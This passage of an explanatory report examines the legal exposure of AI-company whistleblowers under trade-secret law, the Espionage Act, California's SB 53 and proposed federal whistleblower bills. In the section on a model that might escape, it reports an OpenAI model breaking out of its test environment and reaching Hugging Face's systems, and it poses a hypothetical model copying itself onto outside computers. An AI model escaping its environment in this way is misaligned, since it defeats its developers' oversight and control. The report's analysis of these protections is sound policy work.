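| Civil trade-secret claim | Disclosing a commercially valuable secret | The company, then a civil court | Damages and a court order |
| Criminal trade-secret charge | Taking a secret for someone else's economic benefit | Federal prosecutors, then a jury | Up to ten years in prison |
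| Espionage Act charge | Disclosing national defense information | Federal prosecutors, then a jury | Up to ten years in prison per count |

A contract can deter people even if no court would enforce it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says that a company might well lose a lawsuit against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of one could still keep an employee quiet.

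Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. At an AI company this could include training methods and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over the disclosure of its trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which is separate from the Espionage Act of 1917, makes trade-secret theft a crime. If no foreign government is involved, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An engineer who takes code to a competitor is much more likely to meet that requirement than one who warns a newspaper.

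The 2016 law also gives people immunity from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This is real protection, but it does not cover disclosures to the press, and it may not cover dangers that involve no violation of law, which is what worried the letter's signatories.

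### When could the Espionage Act apply?

The Espionage Act does not cover most of what AI employees know, because courts require that the government itself has closely guarded the information. If a company tests its own model for its own purposes, the results are ordinarily the company's secret, not the government's. The Act can apply when the company works with classified information.

The risk is clearest for insiders who work on classified contracts. In 2026 the War Department, formerly the Defense Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. One of the two network levels involved handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). An employee with a security clearance who works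 on such a system is in much the same legal position as Snowden was when he was an NSA contractor. If the employee saw a model make a dangerous error in a military operation and described it to a reporter, the description could be national defense information. A court that followed the ruling in Kiriakou's case would not accept good intentions as a defense.

The second possibility comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It orders officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and officials may share their assessments with developers. Under a separate voluntary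 framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements, among others. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a mandatory license for new models. It does not mention the Espionage Act or whistleblowers.

The order therefore creates no new crime, but it could give more AI employees access to information that the Espionage Act already covers. Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can break into power plant control systems, and shares this classified result with the developer. An engineer with a clearance believes the company will release the model anyway and tells a journalist about the result. Prosecutors could argue that the result relates to the national defense, that the government guarded it closely, and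 that the engineer knew the journalist had no right to receive it. They would also have to meet the Act's "reason to believe" test, which would be easier to meet the more dangerous the model was.

If the engineer had instead disclosed the company's own test, which found the same weakness, the company could dismiss or sue the engineer, but an Espionage Act case would be much weaker. An employee who has seen both sets of results may find it hard to tell which one a warning reveals. Secrecy about the rules adds to the difficulty. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that leading companies agreed to a review framework in August but that the administration does not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to models under review, which would mean fewer people could leak anything or notice a problem.

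Lacking a clearance is not a complete defense. *Recipients of “Leaks” May Be Prosecuted, Court Rules* (Aftergood, 2006) describes the ruling in the case of the two pro-Israel lobbyists that the Act can apply to private citizens who receive and pass on secrets. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, but the ruling suggests that an engineer who heard a classified result from a colleague could also be at risk.

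The absence of a classification marking does not necessarily protect an insider from prosecution. A company might, for example, give the government unmarked test results that officials then kept secret. But prosecutors would have a harder time proving that the government had closely guarded the results, especially if the company had its own copies and shared them freely.

Nuclear weapons are a special case because, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this could include the output of an AI model that pieces together a bomb design from public sources. An employee who tested a model for this danger might then hold restricted information that no official had seen. To convict someone of communicating it, prosecutors would have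 to prove that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the information would be used to do so. A general warning that the model is dangerous would reveal far less than the design.

Congress could widen the risk by allowing the government to classify AI research, as some people propose. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment would make it hard for the government to enforce such a scheme by blocking publication in advance. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. But prosecutors in the Obama-era cases sought punishment after disclosure, so they did not have to meet that standard.

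### How close is the comparison?

The most obvious difference is the penalty. Manning spent about seven years in prison, while Kokotajlo risked a large sum of money but did not have to give it up under OpenAI's revised policy. AIWI's account of what happened to the seven signatories who gave their names mentions no criminal charge against any of them. Prison is a remote prospect for an employee without access to government secrets. But a financial penalty can still deter someone if it is large and likely enough. Some people might worry less about an expected prison term of three weeks, roughly the figure per leak referral in the Obama years, than about losing most of their family's wealth.

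Companies can also punish people more easily than the government can. A company can dismiss an employee on its own, while an agency that wants a leaker imprisoned needs the Justice Department to bring charges and a court to convict. But a company also has to keep and recruit staff, which makes it sensitive to bad publicity. OpenAI changed its policy within a week of the Vox story, whereas Drake waited more than three years after the raid on his home for the felony case against him to collapse.

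Job prospects differ even more. AI companies compete for staff, so someone who falls out with one may find work at another, while an intelligence officer who loses a clearance has few such options. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the letter, now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda signed while at Google DeepMind and still leads a research team there. Kokotajlo runs a research organization, the AI Futures Project, and Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion. These are unusually successful people, though, and nobody can check how the six anonymous signatories have fared. Those who stayed silent may also have had less money or fewer job offers.

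AI employees had the weaker legal position in one respect when they published their letter. A government employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger through approved channels can have legal protection even if nobody has broken a law, although this protection doesn't cover giving classified information to the press, and special rules apply in the intelligence agencies. To illustrate the gap in the private sector, Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. It isn't clear that any of this would be illegal. When they wrote in 2025, an employee fired for reporting it confidentially to a government agency might have had no legal remedy.

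## Would AI whistleblower laws remove the risk?

Lawmakers in California and Congress have been trying to help employees like the one Bullock and Arnold imagined, who was fired for a confidential warning about conduct that may have been legal. Their main tool is the anti-retaliation law, which forbids employers from punishing someone for a protected disclosure. Such a law must specify what information it covers, who may receive it, what a punished employee can recover, and whether employees can waive the protection by contract.

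An anti-retaliation law restrains employers but not prosecutors. If an engineer gives a reporter national defense information, the Justice Department can bring an Espionage Act charge even if the law bars the company from firing the engineer. Even without such a law, reporting the same information to an official entitled to receive it is not a crime under the Act.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, starting with fields such as nuclear energy in 1978 (Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). Staff of publicly traded AI companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud (Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). That might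 help an employee who reports that the company lied to investors about a dangerous model, but not one who reports only that the company took a risk.

### What the laws and bills cover

Most of the companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in California, so the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, matters most at present. It forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within the company, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

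California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. Gantt, a Harvard law student, explains that it protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed behaviors. It also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53 itself, and it overrides contracts that would prevent protected reports.

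SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft included contractors, though it set the casualty threshold at 100 people. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

The proposed federal law is much broader. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, not just AI developers. It protects two kinds of report:

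- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
- an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Employees could take either kind of concern to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days without a final decision, go to federal court. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Employees could not sign away these rights by contract, and the company could not force the dispute into arbitration first.

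The Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025. It was still waiting for a vote in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment among more than 500 that senators filed that day but had not yet taken up. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

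A third federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that the draft meets good practice only "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill the strongest. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If the override included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, some employees could lose a protection they already have.

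A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. Unlike the American measures, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when the public faces imminent danger.

### A model that might escape

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had foreseen this. Suppose an engineer at another company finds signs that its new model could escape in a similar way, and continuing the tests breaks no law.

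| Law or bill | Tells a manager | Tells a federal agency | Tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected if the engineer has a safety role and reasonably fears catastrophic harm | Same as for a manager | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act or defense-bill amendment, if passed | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected |

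The draft Great American AI Act would also protect reports both inside and outside the company, though it is still far from becoming law.

SB 53 partly fits the example, because the behaviors it lists include evading the developer's control. But the engineer would also need reason to think that the escape could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. A model getting into another company's computers is alarming, but it doesn't obviously meet that test. Protection also depends on the engineer's job. The law probably protects someone who runs safety tests, but it may not protect a product engineer who notices the same strange log entries.

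Grassley's bill sets a lower threshold. Its "substantial and specific" standard comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. The bill's weak point is the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that this wording forces the whistleblower to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and lets the company point to any response, however cosmetic. The wording could also fail to protect people who speak up quickly, such as an engineer who tells a manager on the day a problem appears, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

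The engineer might do better to describe the problem as a security vulnerability. If the model could copy itself onto outside computers, someone there might acquire it, and the bill would then protect the report regardless of the company's response. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defenses against spies also looks like such a report, although it is less clear whether outside board members would count as people "working for" the company. The bill would not have covered his sharing of a planning document with outside researchers.

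Coverage also depends on who employs the whistleblower. Sayidali and colleagues credit the defense-bill amendment with adding contractors, but Grassley's original bill already includes independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues point out that the original bill leaves out researchers at independent testing organizations, who may be the first to see a model escape but do not work for its developer.

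None of the American measures protects an engineer who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting such disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but not when the information is classified. They call such protection unprecedented in the United States, but that overlooks government workers. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about unclassified plans to cut security on flights.

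These bills would not have solved Daniel Kokotajlo's problem, although his case is a standard argument for them. He wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI in public. Grassley's bill would void a promise not to report dangers to the government or a supervisor, but it could leave in force a promise not to disparage the company in a newspaper. The bill also doesn't forbid companies from asking for overbroad promises. Gitau and colleagues recommend such a ban, modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, because even a void clause can keep people quiet.

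### When the danger is classified

Suppose instead that the engineer has a security clearance and learns of the danger from a classified NSA assessment of the kind Executive Order 14409 provides for. The engineer may discuss it with a manager who has the right clearance and needs to know. But Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act", so an engineer who emailed the assessment to a regulator who lacks a clearance could lose the bill's protection and face prosecution. Giving it to a newspaper would carry the same Espionage Act risk as before.

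Congress created an official route for reporting such secrets in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee of an intelligence agency, or of one of its contractors, can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can contact the committees directly after notifying the inspector general, but must follow the agency head's instructions for doing so securely.

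The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred intelligence agencies from punishing employees, including by revoking their security clearances, for reporting through approved channels. Inspectors general, not courts, review complaints under the directive.

Contractors' staff did not get the same protection. Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor in 2013, could have used the 1998 procedure, but the directive did not stop his employer from firing him for it. A law Obama signed that January protected federal contractors' employees but excluded the intelligence agencies. Congress did not protect intelligence contractors' employees until 2018, so Snowden's claim that he had no safe official route has some force with regard to retaliation, whether or not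 he was right to go to the press.

An AI engineer on an NSA contract would be better protected today than Snowden was, but the 1998 procedure may not cover the engineer's concern. An urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity and cannot be a mere disagreement over policy. A flaw in a system the NSA uses might qualify, but the company's plan to sell the same model to the public might not, even if the evidence of danger is classified. A company that only lends its model to the government for voluntary testing may not be an intelligence contractor.

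### Proving retaliation

Even an employee whom the law clearly protects may find it hard to prove why the company fired them. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in a California court in June 2026. The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* reports his claim that he repeatedly told supervisors xAI was neglecting safety as it developed its chatbot, Grok. He says he reported that Grok discriminated against some racial groups, and also worried that it might guide users in making bombs or biological weapons. According to Kim, his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed such concerns and fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to the company's leaders. Neither Ba nor xAI immediately responded to requests for comment.

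If Kim's dates are right, the timing suggests retaliation, but an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. Under California law, employees need to show only that a protected report contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law also presumes retaliation if the dismissal came within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this. Grassley's bill has a similar contributing-factor test but lacks the 90-day presumption, which Gitau and colleagues want to add.

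These rules help Kim only if his complaints were protected. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, so he would most obviously rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports of illegality. That may be why his lawyers stress that he believed xAI's "disregard for AI safety was unlawful". Racial discrimination by a chatbot might break some law, but it is harder to name a law that a company breaks merely because its chatbot could explain how to build a bomb. Under a "substantial and specific danger" standard, future employees would have much less need to argue that what they reported was illegal.

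An employee who wins may not recover everything they lost, either. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee has yet to earn. If a court counted only cash, double back pay would be 86 to 112 percent of an engineer's normal total pay, so the doubling would do little more than replace the lost equity. Other damages might add to this, but an employee cannot count on them. Foreign staff on work visas can also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs, and the bill does not address immigration status.

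### Objections to the bills

Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Grassley's bill addresses this by limiting who may receive a report. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible, and they doubt that a law that only prohibits retaliation could significantly slow innovation.

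Grassley's bill is a good answer, but its drafters seem to have missed a problem for employees. It would protect the engineer's job after a report about a danger that breaks no law, but it does not extend the existing trade-secret immunity to such reports, so the company might still sue over the secrets they contain. A court could treat that lawsuit as retaliation, but the bill does not specify this, and a cautious lawyer would warn the engineer about the risk.

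Employees will also sometimes be wrong. The bill protects a mistaken report if the employee's belief was reasonable, which is necessary if people are to report dangers before they are certain. A mistake does little harm when the report stays with a manager or an agency, which can check it before anyone acts. The requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" excludes vaguer fears, and Bullock and Arnold expect that highly speculative warnings would probably not be protected. That could exclude some of the concerns in the Right to Warn letter, such as human extinction, unless an employee could tie them to a particular model and evidence.

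Another objection is that a warning can itself be dangerous, because an engineer who explains exactly how a model escapes, or how it helps someone make a weapon, may help others do the same. This is a strong reason to keep technical details out of the press, and the restriction on recipients largely answers the objection. LawAI also recommends a designated government office experienced in handling sensitive AI information. Grassley's bill creates no such office, so an employee would have to work out which agency to approach and whether it could keep the details safe.

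### A public-interest defense

A change to the Espionage Act would have mattered more to the people charged under Obama than any employment law. In *The Public Interest Defense*, Thoelecke (2026) favors letting leakers argue in court that a disclosure served the public, and draws on a proposal by Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor. Under Benkler's version, the leaker must have exposed conduct that reasonably appeared illegal or showed systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. The leaker must also have taken reasonable steps to limit the harm and chosen a channel suited to informing the public. The government could defeat the defense only with clear and convincing evidence that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and outweighed the expected benefits.

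Snowden's case is the best argument for the idea. His disclosures led to reforms, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. (Thoelecke writes of a ruling that found NSA programs unconstitutional, but this one did not.) It seems unjust that a jury deciding whether to imprison Snowden could not consider that he had exposed an unlawful program.

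The first objection is that an official who sees one part of an operation may not know which agents or methods a disclosure will endanger, and a guilty verdict years later does not undo the damage. Prosecutors may also have to reveal more secrets to prove at trial that a leak did harm. Benkler's heavy burden of proof would make this worse, and the government might drop strong cases to avoid disclosing them. Judges can review some evidence in private, but a jury has to be told about the harm in order to weigh it.

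Benkler's conditions do reduce the danger, because not every leaker would meet them. Chelsea Manning would have struggled to show that she took reasonable care with so many documents. John Kiriakou would have had to explain how naming a covert officer exposed wrongdoing. Snowden would have had a good argument about the phone records and a weaker one about any documents on lawful spying abroad. A narrow defense like this seems worth having, at least where a court has since found the exposed conduct illegal, because the jury would not have to guess whether the public had a reason to know.

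Congress has shown little interest in reforming the Espionage Act. The Espionage Act Reform Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in 2022, would have required proof of intent to harm the United States or help a foreign government. But it made an exception for people with security clearances who had signed nondisclosure agreements, so it would probably have helped none of the eight Obama-era defendants. Another proposal that Thoelecke describes would leave the crime unchanged and have judges consider the leak's public benefit at sentencing.

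An AI engineer who gave a newspaper the classified assessment might be able to use Benkler's defense if officials had ignored the danger and the engineer had withheld the technical details. Thoelecke would also require the engineer to have tried official channels first, or to show that they were futile. The engineer wouldn't learn whether the defense had worked until the end of a trial, and by then would probably have lost the clearance and the job and paid years of legal bills.
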